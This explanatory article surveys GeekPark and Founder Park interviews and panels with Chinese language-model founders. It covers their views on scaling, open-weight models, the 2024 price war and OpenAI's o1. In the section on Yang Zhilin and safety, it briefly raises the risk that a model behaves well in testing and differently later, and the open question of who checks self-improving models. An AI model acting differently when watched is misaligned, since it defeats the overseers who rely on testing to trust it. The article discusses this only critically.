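# Founder Park's interviews with the founders of Chinese large language model companies

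## Founder Park and its founder interviews

Founder Park is a community and media channel for technology founders. It belongs to GeekPark (极客公园), a Beijing media and events company that Zhang Peng, a magazine publisher, founded in 2010. He is not the Zhang Peng who runs Zhipu, a Beijing company that builds AI models.

From 2023 onwards, GeekPark and Founder Park published long conversations with the founders of China's large language model companies, which build the kind of system that powers ChatGPT. The founders discussed artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term they use loosely for AI that can do most intellectual work a person can, and whether larger models would achieve it. They also discussed whether to give models away, how to compete with American laboratories and where revenue would come from. Some spoke very early. Wang Xiaochuan, for example, gave his first GeekPark interview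 about a hundred days after starting his company.

That company is Baichuan. Wang, the former head of the search engine Sogou, founded it in April 2023, and it soon raised over $300 million from Alibaba, Tencent, Xiaomi and others, according to Li Jingya's *New unicorn is born*. His last co-founder, Ru Liyun, had left by July 2026, according to TMTPost's *百川最后一位联创离职，王小川是如何掉队的* ("Baichuan's last co-founder leaves: how Wang Xiaochuan fell behind").

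Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, was also founded in April 2023. Its founder, Yang Zhilin, is a machine-learning researcher with a doctorate from Carnegie Mellon. Tech Buzz China's *YANG Zhilin (杨植麟)* (2026) lists Alibaba and Tencent among the company's investors and gives a reported valuation of $20 billion in May 2026.

The interviews use several technical terms. Pre-training is the first and longest stage of building a language model, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection. The scaling law is the observation that a model's prediction error falls predictably as computing power, data and model size grow. Each tenfold increase in computing power cuts the error by roughly the same proportion, so a company can estimate how much a larger model will improve before paying to train it. The law does not cover whether a lower error leads to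 AGI or to a product that people will pay for. An open-weight model, which founders usually call "open source", has trained parameters that anyone may download and run. Customers can use a closed model only through its owner's product or paid interface. Moonshot's Kimi K3 is open-weight, and by July 2026 it came close to the leading closed models on some benchmarks and passed them on others, according to the podcast Silicon Valley 101 in TMTPost's *对话叶奇意* ("A conversation with Ye Qiyi").

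### GeekPark's business and audience

Most of the public information about how GeekPark earns money comes from conference biographies of its founder, Zhang Peng (Jack Zhang in English). He started the magazine *Business Value* in 2009 and GeekPark a year later. *Peng Zhang*, his biography for the 2016 re:publica conference in Berlin, lists online content, regular events, consulting for start-ups, annual innovation awards and a festival every January. SXSW's similar biography, also titled *Peng Zhang*, adds investment. SXSW notes that participants supply these descriptions, so they are GeekPark's own account. The World Economic Forum's *Zhang Peng* says he has also advised and lectured at other companies as a guest consultant. An outside journalist called GeekPark a "tech innovation advocacy forum" in IT Business Edge's *China, U.S. Can Learn from Each Other, Chinese Tech Entrepreneur Says*.

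A founder interviewed by GeekPark could therefore also be its consulting client, a speaker at its events or the head of a company in which it holds shares. None of the biographies lists clients or holdings, and GeekPark is not among the Moonshot investors that Tech Buzz China lists. The possibility still affects how much pressure to expect from the interviewer, because an organisation that needs founders to attend its festival and buy its advice has reason to stay on good terms with them.

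Founder Park's audience includes possible investors, partners and recruits for the founders it interviews. In July 2026 it published the programme for a gathering in Singapore, *全议程来了！* (2026) ("The full agenda is here!"), which advertised the entrepreneurs Jing Kun and Liu Jingkang, the AI companies OpenAI and AMI Labs, and more than 50 investment firms. Speaking to this audience probably encourages founders to make confident statements about strategy and discourages frank ones about cash or failed training runs.

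Whether sponsors shape GeekPark's text is harder to establish. In July 2026 it published GeekPark's *AI 创业者，涌向张江 AI 创新小镇* (2026) ("AI founders flock to the Zhangjiang AI innovation town"), a long and admiring article about a business park in Shanghai. Readers learn that new companies get shared desks free for six months, that office rents start at one yuan per square metre a day, and that more than 200 AI companies arrived in the first half of 2026. The general manager of the park's own service company provides much of the explanation, and every comparison with other places favours the park. The last paragraph invites readers to visit. (The editing was not close: the introduction gives the area as 20,000 square kilometres, about three times the size of Shanghai, where the body of the article has two.)

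The article has no sponsor label. The park may have paid for it, or the writer may have liked the place. The article is not evidence that anyone paid for the conversations with Wang or Yang. Those conversations also have no label, but a reader who does not know GeekPark's labelling practice can infer little from that.

### How the formats shape the answers

Founders have the most room to make their case in one-to-one interviews. In March 2025 GeekPark interviewed Li Bojie, an engineer who left Huawei to start a company. The interview is available in English on Li's website, 01.me (2025). Asked for his views on the chip industry, Li says that a company with good chips and low prices can still earn a large margin, cites figures from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, and praises Huawei's position. GeekPark next asks why he left Huawei. It does not ask how DeepSeek calculated its margin or whether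 Li, as a former employee, is the best judge of Huawei. Such an interview is good evidence of what a founder wanted to say on a given date, but much weaker evidence that the founder's claims were true.

Long interviews help to some extent, because the speaker has to give reasons as well as slogans. Tech Buzz China's *WANG Xiaochuan (王小川)* (2026), a catalogue entry on the Baichuan founder, lists GeekPark's 2025 interview with him under a headline that advertises ten thousand characters of conversation. However, GeekPark's headlines for both the 2023 and the 2025 interview put Wang's view of himself in the first person: he has found his "uncharted territory", or he will stop pleasing others and solve his own problem. A reader who sees only the headline gets the founder's own summary of his position.

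Most of these conversations are published as edited transcripts. Editors remove repetition, join answers together and sometimes change the order, but the result looks like verbatim speech. *对话智谱、银河通用、光轮、滴普* (Liu Yaqiong and Liu Jingfeng, 2026), the outlet Jiazi Guangnian's transcript of a panel with Zhipu and three other companies, includes a note that the outlet edited the text and made small cuts without changing the meaning. Readers can't tell from such a note whether the speakers also saw the text and asked for changes. It is also unknown whether GeekPark lets founders approve transcripts before publication, so it is safest to use an edited transcript as evidence of a speaker's general position and to put less weight on a single striking phrase.

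On a conference panel, founders speak in front of an audience, their rivals and a host with its own interests. In September 2024, Zhang Peng of GeekPark moderated a panel at Apsara, the annual conference of Alibaba's cloud business. His guests were Yang Zhilin, Jiang Daxin of the model company StepFun, and Zhu Jun, chief scientist of the video-generation company Shengshu. According to Geopolitechs' English transcript, *A conversation between 5 founders of leading Chinese AI startups*, Zhang opened by praising the confidence of an earlier speech by "Mr. Wu", the head of Alibaba, which hosted the event and had invested in Yang's company, Moonshot. He then asked each guest in turn whether progress towards AGI had sped up or slowed down. Jiang said it had sped up, and Yang and Zhu agreed.

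Zhang summed up by asking any outsiders who thought progress was slowing, "What more do you want?" Later, after Yang had called technical uncertainty an opportunity, Zhang suggested to him, "Uncertainty is actually a good thing, right?" At the start, he had described his own side as the people who usually watch the players. A moderator who shares the guests' outlook can draw out clear explanations, and several of the answers at Apsara are clear. But the three guests agreed one after another, on an investor's stage and with the moderator's encouragement, so their answers should not be counted as three independent judgements. A panel also gives each guest only a few minutes per question, with competitors listening.

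Podcasts keep more of the original speech, including hesitations and second attempts at an answer. The outlet LatePost recorded a podcast with Wang on AI and medicine in February 2025, and it is a useful check on the interview GeekPark published six months later. However, hosts can still cut a recording, and a founder who has given the same talk many times will sound fluent in any medium.

Republication also makes the pieces harder to date. On 29 September 2026 the portal Sina reposted Founder Park's *张鹏对谈王俊煜、李志飞* (2023), in which Zhang Peng of GeekPark and two entrepreneurs discuss what ChatGPT's plug-ins would do to the internet industry. The page shows the repost date at the top, and a line further down gives the original publication date on Founder Park's WeChat account as 12 April 2023. Similarly, Sina ran the Singapore programme on 28 September with the words "seven days to go", although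 Founder Park had first published it on 27 July.

In the same two days, the portal NetEase posted a batch of pieces that look older than their dates. *张鹏对谈汪华、袁进辉、胡修涵* (2026) is a discussion of how start-ups could survive 2025, and *和大模型创业者聊一聊* (2026) is about the openings ChatGPT had left for Chinese founders. In *李彦宏复盘文心一言* (2026), Robin Li of the search company Baidu considers how far its chatbot, Ernie Bot, trailed GPT-4. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and had already released GPT-6 Astra by the date on NetEase's copy, so quoting Li's remarks as a view from 2026 would misdate them by at least one generation of models.

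### Who conducted which conversation

Interviews are easily credited to the wrong outlet, because the same few founders spoke to many outlets and the transcripts circulate without their source. The most important case is Yang Zhilin's two long interviews of February 2024. Overseas Unicorn, a Chinese publication on technology investment, conducted one, and Tencent News conducted the other. Neither is a GeekPark or Founder Park interview. Tech Buzz China makes such mistakes more likely by quoting Yang from an interview that it dates 4 March 2024 and giving a headline but no outlet.

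Two men named Zhang Peng (both 张鹏) add to the confusion, and Geopolitechs has published interviews involving each of them in English. In the Apsara interview, Zhang Peng is the founder of GeekPark and asks the questions. In *An exclusive interview with Zhipu CEO*, Zhang Peng is the head of Zhipu, and the interviewer is Fang Sanwen, founder of the investors' platform Xueqiu. Tech Buzz China also lists a GeekPark piece of June 2024 in which four model founders, among them Wang, Yang and a "Zhang Peng", discuss AGI, the scaling law and price cuts. This must be the Zhang Peng of Zhipu, since the headline refers to four founders of model companies. NetEase's automatic tagging of the piece on surviving 2025 wrongly links its Zhang Peng to a fifteenth-century Ming dynasty official.

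The table lists the conversations with founders and heads of model companies that have a confirmed outlet or host. The dates and credits for Wang's three GeekPark pieces and the LatePost podcast come from Tech Buzz China's catalogue. The GeekPark and Founder Park dates are publication dates, except for Apsara.

| Date | Guests | Who conducted it | English text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 April 2023 | Li Zhifei of the voice-AI company Mobvoi, with Wang Junyu | Zhang Peng of GeekPark, for Founder Park | None confirmed |
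| 23 July 2023 | Wang Xiaochuan | GeekPark | Headline only |
| February 2024 | Yang Zhilin | Overseas Unicorn | None confirmed |
| February 2024 | Yang Zhilin | Tencent News | None confirmed |
| 16 June 2024 | Wang Xiaochuan, Yang Zhilin, Zhang Peng of Zhipu and a fourth founder | GeekPark published it; moderator unconfirmed | Headline only |
| September 2024 | Yang Zhilin, Jiang Daxin, Zhu Jun | Zhang Peng of GeekPark, at Alibaba's Apsara conference | Geopolitechs |
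| 11 February 2025 | Wang Xiaochuan | LatePost (podcast) | Headline only |
| 14 August 2025 | Wang Xiaochuan | GeekPark | Headline only |
| 10 January 2026 | Yang Zhilin and Tang Jie, founder of Zhipu, among others | Tsinghua University and Zhipu, at their AGI-Next summit | ChinaTalk |
| 23 October 2026 | Zhang Peng of Zhipu, with three other executives | Zhang Yijia of Jiazi Guangnian | None confirmed |
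| Undated | Zhang Peng of Zhipu | Fang Sanwen of Xueqiu | Geopolitechs |

The Apsara conversation is the only confirmed one with StepFun's founder. There is no confirmed conversation with the founders of MiniMax or 01.AI, two other Chinese model companies. 01.AI is unrelated to Li Bojie's site, 01.me. Zhipu's chief executive appears three times, questioned by Xueqiu, by Jiazi Guangnian and, in June 2024, by a moderator whose name is unconfirmed.

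Readers who don't know Chinese have few texts to choose from, and the English versions are somewhat removed from what the speakers said. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) is an abridged translation of a transcript that an influencer account, Cyber Zen Heart, released after the January summit. The Apsara transcript has small faults. Its headline refers to five founders, but the introduction names four people, one of whom is the moderator and another a chief scientist. Zhang's first question places the release of ChatGPT about 18 months earlier, though it was nearly 22 months, and two speakers refer to OpenAI's o1 model as "GPT-o1". Either the speakers or the translator could have made these last two errors, and the English text doesn't show which.

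## What the founders believed at the start, 2023 to early 2024

In their first year as founders, Wang Xiaochuan and Yang Zhilin disagreed about most business questions. Wang wanted to build a Chinese OpenAI, released his first models for anyone to download, and planned to sell to other businesses. Yang disliked the comparison with OpenAI, expected closed models to stay ahead, and built a chatbot for consumers.

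### Wang Xiaochuan's first hundred days

The full text of GeekPark's July 2023 interview with Wang is unavailable, so it is unclear what he meant by "uncharted territory" (无人区, literally "a zone without people") in the headline. His statements to other outlets in April and August 2023 are the closest substitute.

He probably did not mean language models in general, because that field was already crowded. On 10 April he wrote in an open letter that Baichuan would aim to become the Chinese version of OpenAI. Two other well-known entrepreneurs, Wang Huiwen of the delivery company Meituan and the investor Kai-Fu Lee, had recently announced a similar ambition (Dou, 2023, *Sogou Founder Sets Up USD50 Million AI Startup*). By late May Chinese developers had released at least 79 models with more than a billion parameters, according to Pandaily's *Baichuan Unveils 3rd Large Model*.

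Wang thought Baichuan could match ChatGPT within the year but would need two or three years to reach GPT-4 and GPT-5, according to TMTPost's *Sogou Founder Wang Xiaochuan Aims to Create China's OpenAI* (2023). He also wanted to have the best language model in China by late 2023. He thought search, his old business, was very close to large models. In July 2026 the outlet Damo Finance recalled that one of his slogans from the founding period was to be one step slower than OpenAI on ideals but three steps faster on putting the technology to use.

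Wang compared the American and Chinese contests at a press conference on 8 August 2023, two weeks after the GeekPark interview. Pandaily reported him as saying that there was no suspense left in the American contest, but that nobody yet knew who would build the best model in China, and that the winner did not have to be a big company. Li, in *Baichuan Intelligence releases third large model*, instead reported him as saying that the US had clearly embraced open-source models. Pandaily's version fits better with the rest of the remark, and Li's short report contains at least one mistake, giving $500,000 where Pandaily gives a valuation of $500 million.

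Baichuan released its first model, the seven-billion-parameter baichuan-7B, as open source in June 2023, two months after the company was founded. An employee told TechNode that the team had begun training it at Sogou, which helps to explain the speed (*Sogou founder unveils open source LLM in AI venture*, 2023). A 13-billion-parameter model followed on 11 July. Wang explained in August that Baichuan was a latecomer and used open models to show its technical strength, since Zhipu and MiniMax already had a reputation. He also predicted that 80% of companies would use open models, because they were compact and because closed ones adapted poorly to many uses. Pandaily reports no basis for the figure.

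He favoured openness for commercial reasons, not on principle. He said businesses would need both open and closed models, and Baichuan planned to offer its third and largest model, Baichuan-53B, through an API from September. He pictured an industry with three layers: customers with real tasks, service firms in the middle, and model companies such as his own behind them. He accepted that selling to businesses might have less growth potential than selling to consumers, but thought the demand was more certain. Baichuan would turn to consumer products later.

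In September 2023, TMTPost quoted the computer scientist Zhang Bo as saying that academics urgently needed open models like Baichuan's to study why language models invent facts and how to explain what they do.

Wang had long been interested in medicine, and it was one of several uses he had in mind for his models. After leaving Sogou in 2021, he spent most of his time applying mathematical models to the life sciences, and he started a company, Five Seasons Smart Health, to work on brain health and sleep. According to Damo Finance, when he founded Baichuan he pledged to spend the next twenty years contributing to life science and medicine. But in April 2023 he named health care alongside search and education, and Pandaily's long account of the August press conference doesn't mention medicine. Damo Finance was also writing after Baichuan had turned to medicine, which may make the pledge look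 more like a plan than it was. Tech Buzz China quotes Wang as saying that medicine is not a narrow speciality because any AI technique has a use there, but the quotation is undated and may well come from after that turn.

### Yang Zhilin's case for scale

Yang set out his position in interviews with Overseas Unicorn (21 February 2024) and Tencent News (29 February). ChinaTalk's *Moonshot AI's AGI Vision* is an English translation of the first. Tencent News spoke to him while Moonshot was raising more than $1 billion in a round led by Alibaba, so he had a strong incentive to persuade investors that expensive training runs would pay off.

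A year earlier, one night in the United States around the beginning of 2023, he had estimated the computing power he would need, the cost of training and running a model, and the likely number of users. He concluded that he had to raise at least $100 million within a few months. He told few people, because he thought no one would believe it possible. He said investors were ready for only about a month, because before February 2023 they had not yet reacted to ChatGPT, and by April it would have been too late.

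Yang told Tencent News that within three years there would be "some degree of AGI", meaning AI could do many of the things people do today, perhaps better. He did not give a strict definition of AGI.

Yang argued that an architecture, the basic design of a model, justifies a very large training run only if it is both general and scalable. It is general if every kind of problem fits into it, and scalable if more computing power keeps improving the results. BERT, a popular language model of 2019, was not general because it could never write an article, however large its developers made it. Yang also ruled out diffusion, the method behind many image generators. The transformer, the design that most language models use, passed both tests for text. It did not yet pass them for a three-dimensional world or for all the files on a hard drive, and Yang saw the tokenizer, the component that cuts data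 into small units called tokens, as the main obstacle.

Given such an architecture, Yang thought that predicting the next token would be enough. He rejected the usual objection that a probabilistic system cannot be reliable about facts, because probabilities can be concentrated or spread out as the task requires. A model asked for the capital of China assigns more than 99% probability to the first character of "Beijing", but when it writes a novel, it can spread the probability over many possible next words. A good enough predictor therefore learns which things in the world are certain and allows for several possibilities elsewhere.

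Tencent News asked Yang about the doubts of Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who had once written a paper with him. LeCun held that language models trained in this way cannot learn true knowledge of the real world, and that larger ones would make more errors. Yang agreed that the faults existed but saw "no fundamental bottleneck". He argued that once tokens could represent everything, the same method would produce a general model of the world. LeCun had also called it wasteful to model the world by generating pixels. Yang replied that a model that compresses video well enough should be able to generate it, and he doubted that a model unable to generate video had really compressed it. He thus defended generation as a test of understanding but did not answer LeCun's complaint that it was wasteful.

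When Tencent News asked Yang how likely the scaling law was to ultimately fail, he said "About 0." The claim is weaker than it sounds because he used the term very broadly. He said that the fine adjustment of a model's behaviour after pre-training had its own scaling law, and that products that learn from their users would have one too. Designs that activate only part of a model at a time, in his view, merely changed the scaling curve. If every method that improves with more resources counts as scaling, almost no result could show that scaling has failed. Yang could therefore later move his emphasis from pre-training to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, without withdrawing the claim.

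His figures for computing power are easier to check. The best models of early 2024 took between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, and he was confident of reaching 10²⁶ within a year. (ChinaTalk glosses the unit as operations per second, but the figures make sense only as totals for a whole training run.)

Yang estimated that reaching AGI would cost hundreds of billions of dollars more, reasoning that models had to grow by at least another hundred to a thousand times. He put the cost of training GPT-4 at tens of millions of dollars. A thousand times that is tens of billions, so his estimate for AGI, which he did not break down, must either cover more than one training run or assume growth of well over a thousandfold. Either way, the sum was far more than the roughly $1.3 billion Moonshot had raised by Tencent News's count, and Yang accepted that the business would eventually have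 to pay for the research. He expected an AGI company to charge for each completed task and to earn money from advertising.

### Long context and data that models make themselves

Moonshot's first product, Kimi, could process 200,000 Chinese characters at once, which Yang traced to a decision he made as soon as he founded the company. He told Overseas Unicorn that every advance in language models had in effect lengthened the context. By his count, word2vec, a method from about 2013, used about five words, recurrent networks about 20, a later variant several dozen, and the transformer thousands. Models in early 2024 could handle hundreds of thousands. He said a context of a billion would eliminate today's problems.

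The sequence is suggestive but does not isolate the cause, because computing power and training data also grew enormously over the same decade, and either could account for much of the progress. Yang warned against treating context length as a score. He wanted "lossless" context, meaning the model keeps the details of a long text and can reason about them.

Yang's commercial case for long context was based on personalisation. Companies usually adapted a model to a purpose by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a narrower set of examples. Yang expected fine-tuning to disappear. Instead, the model's context would hold a user's whole history with it, and the model would treat that history as one very long instruction. Instructions of ten words would grow to ten thousand and then perhaps a million. Competitors could not copy the history, so users would have a reason to stay. He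 pointed out that ChatGPT at the time gave much the same answer to the same prompt regardless of who had been using it or for how long.

Customers also used Kimi in ways Moonshot had not planned. Some uploaded batches of résumés for it to screen, a task the company had not thought to test before launch. Yang took this as evidence that users will find applications for a general model themselves.

The last part of his technical argument was about the shortage of data. He compared AI to a black box with two cables, one for power and one for data. He expected the supply of text to become a bottleneck in 2024, and images and video to postpone the problem by a year or two. After that, the box would have to work with the data cable unplugged, with models generating their own training material. This was already fairly easy in mathematics and programming, where the problems are well defined, but he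 admitted that nobody had a complete solution for general problems.

Yang predicted that by 2025 or 2026, most of a model's computation would run on data the model had produced itself. Generating that data might take ten times as much computation as the training that followed. He thought this would also ease the demand for electricity, because many separate sites can generate the data, whereas conventional training needs one enormous cluster. He acknowledged that this would move the consumption more than reduce it, calling the idea a form of energy conservation in the physics sense.

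### Closed models and the argument over early products

Yang disagreed with Wang about open models. He told Tencent News that they were behind closed ones and that he saw no sign of the gap closing. Traditional open-source software improves because anyone can contribute to it, he argued, but open models came from a few central developers, and outsiders often lacked the computing power to test their contributions. He expected talent and money to gather around the closed models. He also thought a company with a leading model would have little reason to give it away, so open models would mostly come from laggards, or be small models released to disrupt the market.

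He gave Overseas Unicorn the example of Stable Diffusion, an open image generator. Its users were so scattered that their activity did little to improve it, while customers' use of Midjourney, a closed service, helped improve that product.

Wang's explanation for Baichuan's open releases, that he had entered late and needed to prove himself, fits this account fairly well. Wang expected most companies to use open models, while Yang expected the best models to be closed, and they could both have been right. But Yang's reasoning left out companies that might gain more from wide adoption than from secrecy, and Moonshot itself later released open-weight models.

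His dispute with Zhu Xiaohu, managing partner of the venture capital firm GSR Ventures, was largely about the same question. Zhu invested only in applications of large models. According to Tencent News, he argued that the hardest task was finding product-market fit, meaning enough demand to sustain a business. If ten people could not find it, a hundred would not either, so spending more money was pointless. He also argued that two or three months of training on LLaMA, Meta's open model, would already give a company something good enough to replace human workers.

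Yang said he was thinking about the next ten or twenty years, and that companies in a hurry to find a market were likely to lose it. Many firms had built customer-service and dialogue systems from specialised parts, and general models then did the same work without those parts. He conceded that image generation and copywriting were exceptions, because current models already added a great deal of value there. But he said a company that worked only on applications might be "crushed in a year".

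The interviewer suggested that such a company could quietly switch to a better model when one appeared. Yang replied that the company could not outgrow the model companies, and when the interviewer raised open models, he said they were behind. His case against Zhu depends on his forecast about closed models, because if good open models are available, an application company can switch models and keep its customers. Zhu's case also has a weakness, since an application that anyone can build on a free model is easy to copy. Zhu was not there to respond, and Yang did not address his point about cost.

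Yang thought it unacceptable for a company to have no users and no revenue, and he told Overseas Unicorn that a company that cared too little about its users might never reach AGI. He had decided from the first day to focus on consumers, and he refused the safer business of selling to companies, which Wang had chosen. He said that winning that market would mean nothing to him.

Yang also refused the label that Wang had embraced. He said Moonshot did not want to be "China's" anything, because any true AGI company would have to be global. He hoped to combine OpenAI's idealism about technology with the commercial sense of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. He accepted that China was behind for now. OpenAI had just shown Sora, its video generator, before Chinese companies had matched GPT-4. Yang expected a gap to persist for some time, but thought the best Chinese companies might lead in some areas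 after two or three years of groundwork. He did not expect chips to be a major bottleneck for the next year or two, although he had seen the price of a machine jump from 260 to 340 in one day (he gave no unit).

### Yang on safety

Safety took up only a few questions across the two interviews, and Yang answered them briefly. Tencent News asked about the repeated warnings from Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of deep learning. Yang said Hinton's concern showed great confidence in the technology's future growth, and called Hinton the opposite of LeCun. He did not say whether he thought Hinton was right. The interviewer next asked about hallucination, the tendency of models to invent facts, and Yang said scaling would solve it.

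Overseas Unicorn raised interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, which the American company Anthropic had been emphasising. Yang considered it a matter of trust, and argued that nobody would need an explanation if a model almost never hallucinated. His argument covers factual errors that someone can check, but not the risk that a model behaves well in testing and differently later, which is one of the main reasons safety researchers want to look inside.

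Tencent News also asked Yang what he would do to protect humanity if he came to run the dominant AI company. He said it was too early to say, but that Moonshot was willing to work with others in society and put more safety measures into its models. He didn't name any specific measures, and the interviewer moved on to his goals for 2024. When asked what he would least like to see from AGI, he said he was optimistic that it would take civilisation to its next stage.

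These answers lack substance given his own forecasts. He expected that within two or three years AI would keep improving without human data, and he told Overseas Unicorn that models at the level of GPT-6 and beyond could improve themselves completely. Neither interviewer asked who would check such a model's work. TMTPost, Pandaily and Li report no remarks on the subject from Wang in 2023 either.

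## Scaling, price cuts and reasoning models in the 2024 panels

Two events in 2024 tested what the founders had said in their first year. In May, the price of using Chinese large language models fell sharply within a few weeks, and a group of founders discussed the cuts in June. In September, OpenAI released o1, a model that gets better answers by reasoning for longer before it replies, and a group of founders discussed it that month.

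### The June discussion in Beijing

GeekPark's article of 16 June 2024 almost certainly records a session at the annual conference of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a non-profit research institute. Synced's *AI Pioneers Gather at BAAI 2024* (2024) lists a "summit dialogue" on the path to AGI with Wang Xiaochuan, Yang Zhilin, Zhang Peng of Zhipu and Li Dahai, chief executive of the model company ModelBest. BAAI's president, Wang Zhongyuan, also took part and presumably moderated. Tech Buzz China's entry for the GeekPark article names three of the same founders. The founders spoke in Beijing on 14 June, two days before the article appeared. GeekPark therefore seems to have published the conversation without hosting it, and the fourth founder was Li.

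GeekPark's headline lists AGI, the scaling law and the price war, but English-language reporters at the conference wrote about the price war and not about how the founders defined AGI or what they thought of scaling. Remarks made elsewhere cover some of this. Wallstreetcn's *Zhang Peng, CEO of Zhipu AI* (2024) reports that Zhang Peng of Zhipu told the World Artificial Intelligence Conference on 4 July that the essential feature of a large model is its ability to serve many uses with one set of general abilities. He expected the next breakthrough to come from combining language with sight, hearing and touch. Wang gave his view of scaling in September, after o1 appeared. Press coverage of Li deals only with prices.

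### How DeepSeek's V2 began the price war

In May 2024 DeepSeek released an open-weight model called V2. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, was already known for High-Flyer, the quantitative hedge fund that finances DeepSeek. In July he explained the release to Lily Yu of Waves, a sub-brand of the Chinese business outlet 36Kr. Yu put the cost of using V2 at one yuan per million tokens, about a seventh of the cost of Meta's Llama 3 70B and a seventieth that of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo.

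Two design changes made V2 cheap. While a transformer writes an answer, it keeps a record of every earlier token in memory to refer back to, and the size of this record limits how many customers one chip can serve at once. DeepSeek compressed the record with a method called multi-head latent attention, which used 5–13% of the memory the common design needs. DeepSeek also gave V2 a sparse structure, in which each token passes through only part of the model, reducing the arithmetic per token.

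Liang said the price left him a small margin above cost, and that the reaction surprised him. Zhipu followed within five days, though Liang said it cut the price of only an entry-level product and kept its models comparable to V2 expensive. ByteDance was the first to match DeepSeek's price with its best model. *The race to lead China's AI sector heats up* (Lim, 2024) gives ByteDance's price as 0.0008 yuan per thousand tokens, or 0.8 yuan per million, which the company called 99% below the industry average. On 21 May Alibaba cut some of its prices by up to 97%, and hours later Baidu made two of its lighter models free for businesses. The next day iFlytek, another Chinese AI company, announced a price of 0.21 yuan per 10,000 tokens, or 21 yuan per million, about 26 times ByteDance's price.

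Liang believed the big companies had much higher costs than DeepSeek and were selling at a loss, as internet companies had long done to win users. He could not see their accounts, and he had an interest in making DeepSeek look more efficient than its competitors. Wang Fei and Wang Yuxia (2024) of the Chinese think tank CCID attributed the price cuts to falling costs, the wish to collect data and the fight for users. Their explanation is compatible with Liang's, since a company whose costs have halved could still be selling at a loss after cutting its price by nine-tenths.

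Low prices do the most damage to companies that earn most of their income by selling access to their models. If such a company spends three yuan to process a million tokens and the market price falls to 0.8 yuan, it loses 2.2 yuan on every million, and each new customer adds to the loss. A cloud provider can bear the loss for longer because customers who come for the cheap model may also rent its computers and storage. Wang Fei and Wang Yuxia therefore expected the price war to squeeze start-ups while cloud businesses grew quickly. Companies that build applications gain because the model is one of their costs.

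Baichuan was more exposed to the price cuts than Moonshot because it had planned to sell its largest model through an API, while Moonshot's main product was a consumer chatbot. Chen Hanbo (2024), an analyst at the brokerage Tebon Securities, counted Zhipu among the companies that cut prices, and Baichuan, Moonshot and 01.AI among those that did not. Companies that kept their prices protected their margin on each sale but gave customers a reason to leave.

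V2 was also an early counterexample to Yang's February forecast that strong companies would keep their models closed. Liang told Yu that closed models give only temporary protection because others catch up. He thought DeepSeek's lasting advantage was its staff and what they had learned. He also thought the company lost nothing by publishing and earned respect that attracts good researchers. That reasoning suits a laboratory funded by a hedge fund better than one that must show investors revenue.

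### What the four founders said about prices

Wang welcomed the price cuts the most. According to Cheng (2024), in *LLM price war sees cream rise to top*, he said that lower prices would bring in more users and persuade many companies to stop training their own models. He said those companies had started out of fear of falling behind, without noticing that they were really users. Global Times' *CEOs of China's AI startups hail rapid development in domestic market* (2024) reports that he also said their efforts wasted talent and money. Every company that gave up would be a possible customer for Baichuan, but also for Alibaba and ByteDance, whose prices Baichuan could hardly match. Wang does not address this competition in either report.

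Zhang Peng of Zhipu also welcomed the price cuts in June. He compared cheap models to water and electricity, and said that model companies would have more room to grow once people could use them without worrying about the return. He presented Zhipu's own cuts as the result of better technology, "not just a simple price war". Twenty days later, at the July conference, he was much less positive. Wallstreetcn reported him saying that technical progress explained most of the cuts, but that prices had gone beyond normal business logic and the war would not last long. The two statements are consistent if he approved of cuts that matched falling costs and objected to cuts that went further.

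Li thought there was some marketing in the price war, but he expected prices to end up lower than they were in June 2024 and called this the healthy way for model companies to survive. Zhang expected the extreme discounts to pass, so the two disagreed at least in emphasis.

Yang told the audience that Moonshot did not "blindly get involved in price wars" and concentrated on its model's performance. He argued that competition would eventually return to profitability. He estimated that AI did perhaps 1% of the work in a typical workflow, and said that once it did more than people did, companies selling to businesses could avoid a price war. Cheng does not report Yang's reasoning for this. Yang may have meant that a customer who depends on a model for most of a job will pay for quality, which would agree with his February plan to charge for completed tasks. But if several models can do the job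 equally well, the customer can still choose the cheapest.

### What o1 changed

Earlier language models could write out intermediate steps, but most of their training was in continuing text written by people. OpenAI trained o1 with large-scale reinforcement learning on long chains of reasoning, which strengthens the kinds of reasoning that lead to good answers. Over many attempts, the model learns to check its work, notice errors and try another approach.

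The method also let developers improve a model's answers by using more computation on each question, a practice known as inference scaling. A larger pre-training run, by contrast, improves a model once, before anyone uses it. In OpenAI's graphs for o1, a hundredfold increase in computation at the time of answering raised accuracy on a hard mathematics contest from roughly 20% to 80%. The curve for reinforcement learning was only half as steep, and since both graphs have logarithmic axes, the same gain through training alone would take about 10,000 (100 × 100) times as much computation. Both curves rose steadily, but further gains on either were expensive, and customers would have to pay for the longer answers every time.

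In an interview reposted by the investment site Yfchuhai, Wang called o1 an upgrade of the existing paradigm rather than a change of direction. He had earlier compared language models to fast thinking and reinforcement learning to slow thinking, and predicted that the two would merge. He saw o1 as OpenAI finding a path from one to the other. He thought separating the reasoning stage from the answer could help the model generalise, and that feedback from an environment would let it learn things its original data did not contain. He also expected coding to become a core ability of large models, which would use it to solve problems and even improve their own thinking.

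### The Apsara panel on the road to AGI

The panel at Alibaba's Apsara conference took place a week after o1's release. Its three guests had already agreed that progress was speeding up. According to the transcript from Geopolitechs, they disagreed more about how much o1 had settled.

Jiang Daxin of StepFun divided the path to AGI into three stages: simulating the world, exploring it and summarising it. He assigned GPT-4o, OpenAI's model for text, images and sound, to the first stage and version 12 of Tesla's self-driving software to the second. He assigned o1 to the third because he considered it the first language model capable of "System 2" thinking, psychologists' term for slow, deliberate thought. GPT-4 could divide a problem into steps, he said, but followed only one line of reasoning, whereas o1 could explore several.

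He also credited OpenAI with a large step towards making reinforcement learning general. His examples of earlier, narrower successes were DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo and its protein model AlphaFold. (AlphaFold is a poor example, since it learned mainly from known protein structures.)

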